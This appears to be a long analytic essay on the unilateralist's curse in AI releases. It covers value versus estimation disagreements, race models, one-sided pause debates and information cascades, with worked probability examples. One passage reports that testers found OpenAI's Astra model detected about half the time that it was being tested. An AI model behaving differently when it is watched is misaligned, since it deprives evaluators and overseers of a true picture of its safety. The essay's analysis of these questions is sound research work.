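A developer may release a model that others hold back because it underestimates the risk, or because it makes the same estimate but is more willing to accept the risk. Bostrom and colleagues define the unilateralist's curse to cover only the first case, but writers on AI often conflate the two. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine several research teams that could each publish a risky biological model. They write that the "least risk-averse research group" may determine the outcome, then describe that group in the next sentence as the only one that "thinks the benefits outweigh the risks". A group may think so because it is less averse to risk or because it has misread the evidence.

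### The same risk and two decisions

Suppose two developers could release the same model, and both correctly put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. The first counts the loss from a catastrophe as 19 times the benefit of success, so its break-even risk is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The second counts the loss as 4 times the benefit, so its break-even risk is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the benefit is one unit, the release is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1.0 to the first developer and 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5 to the second, so only the second releases the model.

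Neither has made a mistake. If they exchanged all their test results, both would still put the risk at 10% and disagree about whether to release. New evidence would bring them to the same decision only if it moved their estimates below 5%, where both would release, or above 20%, where neither would.

An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether it reflects different values or an error of estimation. A developer releases a model when the odds of catastrophe, multiplied by the ratio of loss to benefit, come to less than 1. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, so a developer that uses a ratio of 4 gets 4/9, or 0.44. A developer that used the stricter ratio of 19 but wrongly put the risk at 2.3% would also get 0.44, and would release the model with the same confidence.

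Adding developers has the same effect whether they differ in their estimates or in their values. In the earlier example of six developers who all accepted a 3% risk, errors alone gave a 47% chance that somebody released the model. Suppose instead that all six know the true risk, 10%, but their break-even odds vary around 3% as widely as their estimates did before, so that for about two thirds of them the highest acceptable risk is between 1% and 8%. The chance of a release is again 47%. If estimates and values both vary that much, and independently, the chance is 70%. Perfect sharing of evidence would then lower it only to 47%, because the differences in values would remain.

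### Why developers weigh the loss differently

One difference in values is how much weight developers give future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), the lead author of the original papers on the curse, calculates what risk people alive today should accept if only their own interests matter. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would extend this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Each person would then lose 40 years in a catastrophe and gain 1,360 from success, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

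The 97% depends heavily on what the calculation counts. It would fall to 5% if extinction meant a loss of about 25,800 years of life per living person, or roughly 350 future lives of ordinary length for each person alive now. This leaves out whatever future people would gain from AI. Someone who cares about all the generations that could follow may think even that number far too low. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper, which took this wider view, showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Discounting the later years of people now alive also lowers the break-even risk. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it is about 44% under the same assumptions about mortality.

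In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the paper's stance was correct, but that it might form part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, another writer on AI risk, read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and called that position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. His reference to present circumstances suggests that he objects partly to the facts Bostrom assumes and partly to the values.

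People also differ over how much weight to give the deaths that delay would cause. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A developer that believes AI could prevent most of these deaths, and counts them as heavily as deaths in a catastrophe, will tolerate more risk than one that thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Bostrom reports that in Jones's model of AI-driven growth, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality.

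A third source is national advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe military leaders who expect a 10% chance of human extinction if they develop a weapon and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. If the weapon would certainly prevent defeat, the leaders will prefer to develop it if they consider defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. Leaders who see a war as a struggle for their country's existence may well think defeat is that bad, while people in neutral countries presumably would not.

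Profit can have a similar effect. A company may agree that a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as success would be good, but count only about a fifth of the harm because the rest would fall on outsiders. It then behaves like the developer with a ratio of 4. This differs from commercial pressure that makes people read evidence too favourably, because this company knows exactly what the risk is. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and manufacture in only 25 months and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. A jury held Ford liable for deaths and injuries, but a defect like that could result from managers either misjudging the danger or accepting it.

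Finally, some people do not think it would be a total loss if AI replaced humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession". They also quote Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, who said that humans would not remain "the crown of creation" but that this was acceptable because they would be part of a larger development towards higher complexity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly regarded AIs as humanity's rightful heirs. These remarks, collected in 2023, are about the long run in general, and none concerns the release of a particular model. But a developer with such a view could agree with everyone else about the probability that AI would displace people and still set its break-even risk much higher.

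*Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that many cultures place sacred values above survival, and that persistent disagreement over AI safety is often a central feature of the problem rather than a simple mistake.

### How much of the disagreement is about values

The most direct evidence suggests that public disputes about extinction come mainly from differing beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down the arguments in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. It compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two sides differed mostly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently, both treated human extinction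 as unacceptable, but they disagreed about, for example, how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Values played a larger part in other disputes. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs. They disagreed on two causal questions, including whether the gains would be concentrated among a few, and on two value questions, including whether the change was desirable given the loss of stability.

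These findings fit the curse better than they fit a conflict of values, but they don't settle the matter for developers. Podcast guests are a different group from the executives who approve a release, and Koçak and colleagues say that people's public arguments may not match their private reasoning. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, against about 9% of their factual claims, so the researchers had to infer many of the value judgments. And two people who both call extinction unacceptable may still weigh it against the benefits of AI at different ratios, such as 4 and 19.

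### Whether it is still a curse

In the model, each step has one true value, so it makes sense to say that a group takes harmful steps too often. When developers' values differ, each step has a separate true value by each developer's standard. The release in the example is worth −1.0 by one standard and +0.5 by the other, and the group acts too often by the first standard and correctly by the second.

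A comment on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, arguing that the conclusion relies on everyone acting for the same common good and fails if actors have "fundamental value differences or subconscious incentives". The commenter thinks this applies to two of the best-known examples of useful defiance. In the commenter's account, the Catholic Church, which opposed Galileo, does not share the commenter's ethical views and so has a different idea of the common good, and most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, had taken part in what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues similarly concede in a note to their 2013 paper that one could doubt whether everyone in Galileo's case was purely concerned with the common good.

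The objection is right that the theorem does not cover developers who disagree only about values. They have no shared mistake to correct, so the word "curse" is misleading. But the argument can still be useful when values differ, because developers who weigh the loss differently can also misjudge the risk, and the one that goes ahead is still more likely than the others to have underestimated it. The objection also groups subconscious incentives with differences of values. An incentive that distorts a developer's estimate produces an error, which the developer would want to correct if it noticed.

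A group can also act more often than most of its members think it should. In the six-developer example with varying values, the middle of the range of break-even risks is 3%, so most of the developers would regard any release at a 10% risk as harmful. The most tolerant developer still determines whether a release happens, and a larger group is likely to have a more tolerant member.

Developers may not be the right people to set the standard. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three actors who could take a step favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable. Such a vote would not always lead to more caution. Bostrom's 2026 reasoning implies that a gravely ill person with little time left might accept a higher risk than a developer would.

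The 2013 paper adds the example of mafia bosses in a cartel, who should not cooperate even if they sincerely believe they are serving the common good. If they followed a norm against acting alone, the cartel would last longer and everyone else would suffer. Developers who all undercounted harm to outsiders could cause the same problem by agreeing with one another.

Differences of values also change what a developer can learn from the restraint of others. Suppose a developer with a break-even risk of 20% sees five others hold back, and knows that they accept only 5%. It learns only that they estimate the risk at more than 5%, as it does itself, so it has little reason to doubt its own estimate. If it wrongly assumed that they also accepted 20%, it would conclude that they thought the model much more dangerous than it did. The correction described earlier, in which each developer reasons as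 the deciding actor, therefore works only if developers know roughly how much risk the others accept.

### How an outsider could tell

The simplest way to tell whether developers disagree about facts or values is to ask what they would do at the same assumed risk. Two companies disagree about the facts if both would release a model at a 2% risk and hold back at 10%, but one estimates the risk at 2% and the other at 10%. If they would choose differently even when both assumed a 10% risk, they disagree about values.

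This requires each company to state its break-even risk, preferably before it tests the model. Developers' leaders have publicly estimated the probability of catastrophe, but those estimates do not include the probability at which they would stop. A stated figure could be insincere, but outsiders could check it against later decisions. If a company said it would stop at 5%, then found a risk of 8% and announced that 10% was acceptable, outsiders could see that its stated figure had not governed its choice.

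A second test is whether a developer changes its mind when the evidence changes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, an example from Bostrom and colleagues, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His values seem to have stayed much the same while his estimates changed.

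The *Progressive* case is harder to classify. In 1979 the American magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments are thought to have known and kept secret. Its staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the weapon, but argued that ending nuclear secrecy was worth that risk. They may have underestimated the danger or valued public scrutiny more than the governments did.

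A developer that does not change its mind has given only weak evidence of different values, though a change of mind is good evidence of an earlier error. In the example, evidence that raised the estimated risk from 10% to 15% should not change the decision of the developer that accepts 20%. People with different starting assumptions can also keep drawing different conclusions from the same evidence for a long time. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts on opposite sides of the AI risk debate worked together for months and hardly converged, even though they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

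Outsiders can also compare how a developer judges its own release with how it judges an equivalent release by a rival. A developer that cares only about the common good should judge them alike, unless it has reason to think its own safeguards are better. That reason is weak for an open-weight release, because users can remove the safeguards. A company that publishes its own weights but calls a rival's equally capable release reckless is probably giving weight to its own advantage.

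### What works for each

If the developers disagree because of errors in estimating risk, they can reduce those errors by sharing test results or letting outsiders repeat the tests. They can also raise their own thresholds for acting, in case they are the most optimistic. None of this would stop the developer in the example that correctly estimates a 10% risk and accepts it.

Koçak and colleagues list bargaining, negotiation that looks for gains to both sides, and partial political settlements as ways to handle disputes over values. The two developers in the example could bargain. If both put the benefit of success at $1 billion, the cautious developer would pay up to $1 billion to prevent the release, and the other should accept anything over $500 million. But such payments would reward companies for threatening to release dangerous models, so a bargain over timing might be better. If another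 six months of safety work would reduce the risk from 10% to 4%, both developers would then be willing to release and would only have to settle who pays for the delay.

Voting partly addresses both problems, because one developer with an extreme estimate or an unusually high tolerance for risk cannot decide alone. In the six-developer example where estimates and values both vary, requiring four of the six to approve would allow the release about 1% of the time, compared with 70% when each decides alone. However, the tolerant developer has no reason to accept the result unless it expects to win other votes or is bound by law. A law can also set the acceptable level of risk directly, which moves the argument over values from companies to legislators.

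Armstrong thinks international negotiations can address both differences of values and errors of estimation. They exist mainly to reconcile interests, but the parties also share information and their estimates of the benefits. He describes the talks as long and tedious, ending when all the powerful parties at least grudgingly accept the result and can overrule the few weaker ones that still object. The resulting standard is therefore mostly that of the powerful parties.

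## How the curse differs from racing

*Racing* means cutting caution because you expect a rival to take a dangerous step first and win the customers, money or power that come with it. A developer can race even if it judges the risk correctly and cares no less than others about a catastrophe. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the commercial version. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that slowing down would be safer.

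Racing is a *collective-action problem*, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, describes the AI slowdown in these terms and compares it with the Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out how to pause their own race until they had safety practices in place.

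The table shows the problem for two developers, A and B, who can each release a dangerous model or hold it back. The payoffs are invented and already include the risk of catastrophe.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both release and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

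In the unilateralist's curse, the two developers get the same payoff as each other in every cell. If the step has V* = −1, both get 0 when both hold back and −1 when either releases. Neither gains by releasing, so a release can only be a mistake.

### Two tests

Two thought experiments help separate the causes of a particular release. The *rivalry test* is whether the developer would still go ahead if no rival could take anything from it. The *agreement test* is whether anyone would still go ahead if every developer knew the true risk. The table gives a hypothetical example for each combination of results.

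| | Someone goes ahead even if all know the true risk | Nobody goes ahead if all know the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes ahead even without rivals** | Difference of values: a developer knows that the risk is 10% and accepts up to 20% | Unilateralist's curse: a charity with no customers publishes a hacking model because it wrongly thinks defenders will gain most |
| **Holds back without rivals** | Racing: a company that would gladly join a worldwide pause keeps training because others do | Both: a company that normally accepts a 3% risk accepts 5% for fear of a rival, and mistakes a 10% risk for 4% |

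The top-left cell also includes steps that really are beneficial, and cases where rivalry and error are each enough on their own.

A developer's attitude to a joint pause is a clue to whether it is racing or underestimating the risk. A company that is only racing should welcome a pause that binds everyone, because the pause removes its reason to go ahead, while a company that underestimates the risk will see it as a waste. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard, according to Shapira in *Special Report*. That answer fits a company that is racing, although he risked little by giving it, since nobody was offering him such a pause.

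Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The clause looks like a rule for racing because a rival's conduct triggers it, but a company with no interest in winning might want a similar clause, since a rival's release can reduce the risk that the company's own release adds.

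Actual releases are harder to classify. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's testers said they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, partly because Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. The company may have feared its competitors, read the evidence more favourably than its testers did, or knowingly accepted the uncertainty. Rivalry can also distort a developer's estimate, in which case removing the rival would remove part of the error.

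### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of an AI race in which competitive pressure leads teams to sacrifice safety for speed. In the model, the danger can also grow as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

A version with two teams shows why. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of precautions, also between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the higher score builds the AI. Suppose each team values only its own safe success and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

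If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, each has a 50% chance of winning when both take the same precautions. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety then gains about one point in its chance of winning. Each team wants to maximise the product of its chance of winning and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Because one trades for the other at about one to one, the product is highest when they are equal, so both teams choose precautions of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

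If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its precautions at half that capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its precautions average 1/3 and the risk rises to 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can set its precautions equal to its lead and still win. The lead also averages 1/3, so the average risk is again 67%, but the risk in a given race depends heavily on how close it is. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 90%.

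The ranking of the last two cases changes if capabilities vary more widely, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Each its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In this version ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know it is weak or closely matched has no special reason to gamble.

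This complicates the advice to share information. Sharing test results reduces errors about the danger, but in a race, sharing capability figures can do harm by revealing that the competitors are nearly level. The internal measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 could make a close rival less cautious, or reassure a rival that turned out to be well ahead. Developers could avoid part of the problem by sharing evidence about dangers without revealing how fast they are progressing, although a test of a dangerous skill often reveals something about progress too.

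### How the cost of a catastrophe can drop out

David Tan, a finance researcher, goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026). He argues that two players who agree about the danger will deploy a powerful AI no matter how bad a catastrophe would be.

One player, the leader, deploys first, and the other is the follower. The AI is worth V and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it is not, both suffer a loss of D. Deployment costs the leader I. The expected payoffs are

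leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, because the catastrophe strikes the follower just as hard. When a player compares leading with following, the term cancels. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear. For deployment to be worth more to the leader than nothing at all, however, V must exceed a threshold that does include D:

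V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose that π is 0.9, the cost I is 9, the follower gets no share of V, and D is 200. Players prefer leading to following once V exceeds 10, but deployment is worthwhile only above about 32. With V = 30, the leader expects −2 and the follower expects −20, so each player wants to lead, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D rises to 2,000, the lower threshold stays at 10 and the upper one rises to about 232, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss.

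Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that waits survives as long as its enemy is also deterred. The worse a war would be, the less attractive a first strike then becomes.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a rival will certainly deploy if the player waits. Tan defends this assumption by saying he is modelling a race already under way. In a 2025 model that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the choice before the race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

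We can relax the assumption by letting q be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits. In the example with V = 30, waiting is then worth −20q and leading is worth −2, so the player should deploy only if q is above 10%. If D is 2,000, the threshold rises to 91%. The size of the catastrophe matters again when a player's restraint might mean that nobody deploys, and a player needs to be more confident that its rival would deploy if the catastrophe would be worse.

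A unilateralist who corrects for the curse assumes that everyone else will hold back, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival will go ahead. A developer that is certain its rival will go ahead has no use for the correction, because it can no longer prevent the step and can only affect who takes it.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is legal liability that makes the leader pay for the harm to both players. Nobody could collect after human extinction, but Tan thinks the threat of liability would still deter the leader, who cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be total or partial. The second is to share the prize. In the example with D = 200, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 41% of the value. Tan's starting assumption that the follower gets almost nothing fits AI that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but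 not the market of 2026, in which several companies sell comparable models.

### Whether Tan's equation describes the curse

Tan then supposes that each player believes its own safeguards are better than its rival's. This belief gives the player an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With D = 200, a player that puts its own probability at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.85 has a premium of 10. Since that exceeds the cost of 9, the player would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. Tan says the resulting equation "formalizes the 'Unilateralist's Curse'".

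Tan's equation describes something other than the curse. In the original model, a step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because a player thinks it matters who deploys. The premium also depends on a rival being about to act. Without one, the player's fear of a catastrophe becomes a reason to wait. A larger D lowers the threshold in the equation, but in the original model a worse outcome makes the step less attractive to everyone and therefore rarer. The equation also omits the number of actors and the spread of their errors, which produce the curse.

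In Tan's case, as in the curse, a player can act from good motives and still be wrong, since two players cannot both have the better safeguards. The curse itself would appear if several players made honest errors in judging their own superiority. Suppose that five developers have equally good safeguards, and that each estimates its advantage over the others with a typical error of five percentage points. The highest of the five estimates will be about 5.8 points too high on average. With D = 200, that is a premium of 11.6, again more than the cost of deployment, and the developer that most overestimates its own safeguards has the strongest reason to go first.

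### How rivalry and disagreement combine

Rivalry makes each developer willing to accept more risk, and disagreement makes it likely that at least one developer's risk estimate falls below what it will accept. The table shows how the two interact in the earlier example of six developers facing a true risk of 10%, giving the probability that at least one of them releases the model.

| Highest risk each developer accepts | All know the true risk | Estimates vary |
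|---|---|---|
| 3%, without rivalry | 0% | 47% |
| 5%, with mild rivalry | 0% | 79% |
| 12%, with intense rivalry | 100% | over 99% |

Mild rivalry alone does no harm here, because all six developers still see that the risk is too high. Combined with varying estimates, it adds 32 percentage points. Sharing evidence about the danger would solve the problem completely in that row but achieve nothing in the bottom row, where the developers already find the true risk acceptable.

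The relative importance of misjudgment and competitive pressure can also change over time. A developer that would never have gone first may follow once an optimistic competitor has released its model, so an honest misjudgment can start a race among companies that had all been willing to wait.

### The dispute over one-sided pauses

In the autumn of 2026, several writers on AI risk disagreed about whether a worried company should stop on its own, partly because they had different views of why companies continue.

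The blogger Scott Alexander had already made fun of how often people confuse a one-sided pause with a joint one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a joint pause by America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander attacked the one-sided version, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under it, companies that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit, and countries that take it seriously should restrict AI even if others do not.

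Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. The fallback is Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies build a lead, pause among themselves when AI becomes really dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe before less careful companies catch up. He argues that if those companies stop now, they give up the lead that Plan C needs. He puts the overall probability of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him about it, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

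Plan C treats the problem as a race, since it assumes the less careful companies will continue. It also depends on a real saviour premium, because the lead is valuable only if the companies holding it are safer than the ones behind. And it involves a good deal of disagreement about risk, since the companies Alexander worries about do not share his fears.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* casts doubt on how quickly rivals would catch up. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would learn from those models about six months later, and the gap might barely change. Restricting computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not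 eliminate it. If these estimates are right, a careful country would lose less by slowing down than Alexander's argument implies. The estimates are less relevant to a single American company, whose closest competitors are other American companies.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, argues that Alexander chose the weakest version of a one-sided pause. Irving prefers a plan in which one leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller research on capabilities, and moves the staff to safety and product work instead of dismissing them. If other companies do not pause in response, it resumes training. A company can also define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

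The payoff table at the start of this section shows what the plan is worth if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. While both release, each gets 1 per round. If A pauses for one round and B does not, A loses 1. If B then joins the pause, A gains 2 in every later round. With five rounds to come, A should try the pause if it thinks B is more than 10% likely to join. This assumes that B is racing and would rather join the pause than have A start releasing again. If B goes ahead because it thinks the risk is small, A's pause does not remove B's reason for going ahead.

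Irving argues that a promise to pause only if others do is no easier to obtain than a commitment to stop alone, even though any company willing to stop alone might be expected to make it. To keep the promise, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really paused and how they will respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that stops first doesn't have to make these judgments until it considers starting again.

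*a frontier ai company should shut down* makes the more drastic proposal that the company close and announce that it does not know how to make its product safe. The post argues that this would strongly signal to governments that the risk of extinction is serious. The argument depends more on ignorance than on rivalry, because the closure would matter by changing what other people believe. If officials already shared the company's estimate of the risk, they would learn little from the closure.

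In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to Plan C on different grounds. He finds it functionally almost the same as the openly nationalist case for American acceleration. In both, powerful AI is dangerous, "we" are the good side, and "we" must therefore build it first. Buterin borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for everyone. He thinks racing ahead to protect the world is a symmetric weapon, since any company or country convinced of its own goodness can use the same argument.

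Buterin's objection comes closest to the logic of the curse, because the problem it identifies is each side's confidence in its own judgment. The rivals of the companies Alexander favours could be just as sincere, in which case sincerity is poor evidence of who should lead, even if the favoured companies are as careful as they think. The objection would be much weaker if an outside body could reliably measure the companies' safeguards, since the companies would no longer be relying on their opinions of themselves. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his view.

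*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length from a reply in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is a joint pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender, just as he would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or want one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

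Pace answers with analogies in which the better side adds to the danger by taking part. In one, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would kill everyone on earth. One country secretly builds up its arsenal to threaten the world with extinction, and another does the same to get there first and stop it. Pace suggests that a government that defeated the first country's plan should not then reward the second country. The two sets of analogies differ in whether the careful party's participation itself makes a catastrophe more likely. A Ukrainian surrender would not reduce a danger that both sides share, but a company that stopped training might reduce one, unless its rivals would have produced the same risk just as soon.

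Mowshowitz accepts that an extreme form of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable forms to help both plans. He flatly rejects the excuse that somebody else will build something dangerous anyway. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also notes that Amodei admits Anthropic can raise industry standards from second or joint first place. If so, a company that wants to influence its rivals has less reason to stay ahead of them.

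On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company needed to strengthen its safeguards and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continue. Dozens of engineers have moved from expanding the models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees are following them. This resembles Irving's plan in its treatment of staff, but the reported condition for ending the delay differs. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, so the restart depends on the company's own progress and not on whether anyone else has paused.

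## What changes after one developer has acted first

The basic model assumes that all actors decide at once. In practice, developers decide in turn and can see some of what the others have done. For example, when Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next pretraining run, other developers learned of the decision before making their own. While every developer is holding back from a step, their restraint is evidence about whether the step is wise. Once one goes ahead, the others may treat that choice as evidence too, and part of the harm may already have happened.

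### What restraint reveals

If all developers act only on their own judgment, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, the order in which they decide doesn't change the chance that at least one goes ahead. With five developers and V* = −1, that chance is 58% whether they decide on the same day or over a year.

A developer that reasons as the deciding actor has already assumed that all the others would hold back, so it learns nothing from seeing them do so. It should therefore use the same threshold (1.23 for six developers) whether it decides first or last.

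Seeing rivals hold back does help a developer that has not made this assumption. If it knows that its rivals would have acted on any positive estimate, its threshold should rise from 0.84 after one refusal to about 4.1 after five, with the same prior and errors as before. The bidding experiments showed that people find it hard to reason about what others would do, and reacting to what others have done may be easier.

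How much a developer can infer from others' restraint depends on why they held back. Suppose publication is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each developer's yes-or-no impression of it is right 70% of the time. If five developers who could publish each judge alone and decline, the odds are about 69 to 1 that publication is harmful. A sixth developer with a favourable impression should still put the odds of harm at about 30 to 1.

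Some of the five other developers may never have judged whether publication would be harmful. They may have had no comparable model, or may have kept their weights private because they sell access to them. If there is only an even chance that each of the five made that judgement, the sixth developer should put the odds of harm at only about 1.6 to 1. If the chance is one in five, its own favourable impression outweighs the evidence from their not publishing, and it should put the probability that publication is good at 60%.

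A company that charges for access has a commercial reason to withhold its model's weights even if it thinks publishing them would be safe, so its restraint is only weak evidence that publishing is dangerous. Withholding a model from paying customers is stronger evidence, because the company gives up income.

If a developer publicly explains why it paused, rivals can better judge whether its reasons apply to them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions. The first reason matters little to a company that intends to publish its weights, but the second applies to everyone. A pause is also weaker evidence of worry if the developer loses little by it. Anthropic's shares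 rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though the delay may not have caused the rise.

### How later developers copy the first

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how sensible people can all copy the same mistake. In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, one of which has a slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine have private information that the other restaurant is better, but the one person who was told otherwise chooses first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out their own information, and goes by reputation. Everyone after them does the same, so all hundred end up in the worse restaurant.

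In an *information cascade*, one person after another copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Suppose developers with comparable models decide one after another whether to publish their weights. Publication is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each developer's private impression is right 70% of the time. Each developer sees what the earlier ones did but not why, and tosses a coin if the evidence seems evenly balanced.

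1. The first developer follows its own impression.
2. The second does the same if its impression agrees with the first developer's choice. If not, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If both have published, the third should publish whatever its own impression is. Even if that impression is unfavourable, the probability that publication is good is still 57%.
4. The fourth developer knows that the third would have published in any case, so it learns nothing new and faces the same choice as the third. So does everyone after it.

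Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third developer is in the same position as the first.

After any such pair of choices, the probability of a cascade on the right choice is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 59.5%, and the probability of one on the wrong choice is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the process starts again. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability 19.5/79, or about 25%, compared with 30% for a single developer, so watching others helps a little. Five developers who voted would be wrong 16% of the time and eleven would be wrong 8% of the time, but a longer queue leaves the 25% almost unchanged.

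Cascades can also protect a group from the unilateralist's curse, because one developer's restraint can lead others to hold back. The table compares six developers who decide without seeing one another's choices with six who decide in turn.

| | Choices hidden | Earlier choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful step: at least one publishes | 88% | 40.5% |
| Good step: nobody publishes | 0.07% | 19.5% |

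If the first two developers hold back, nobody publishes, so a harmful step goes ahead less than half as often. But the group also misses a good step nearly a fifth of the time. The later developers' restraint looks like more evidence than it is, because six refusals may reflect the judgment of only the first two.

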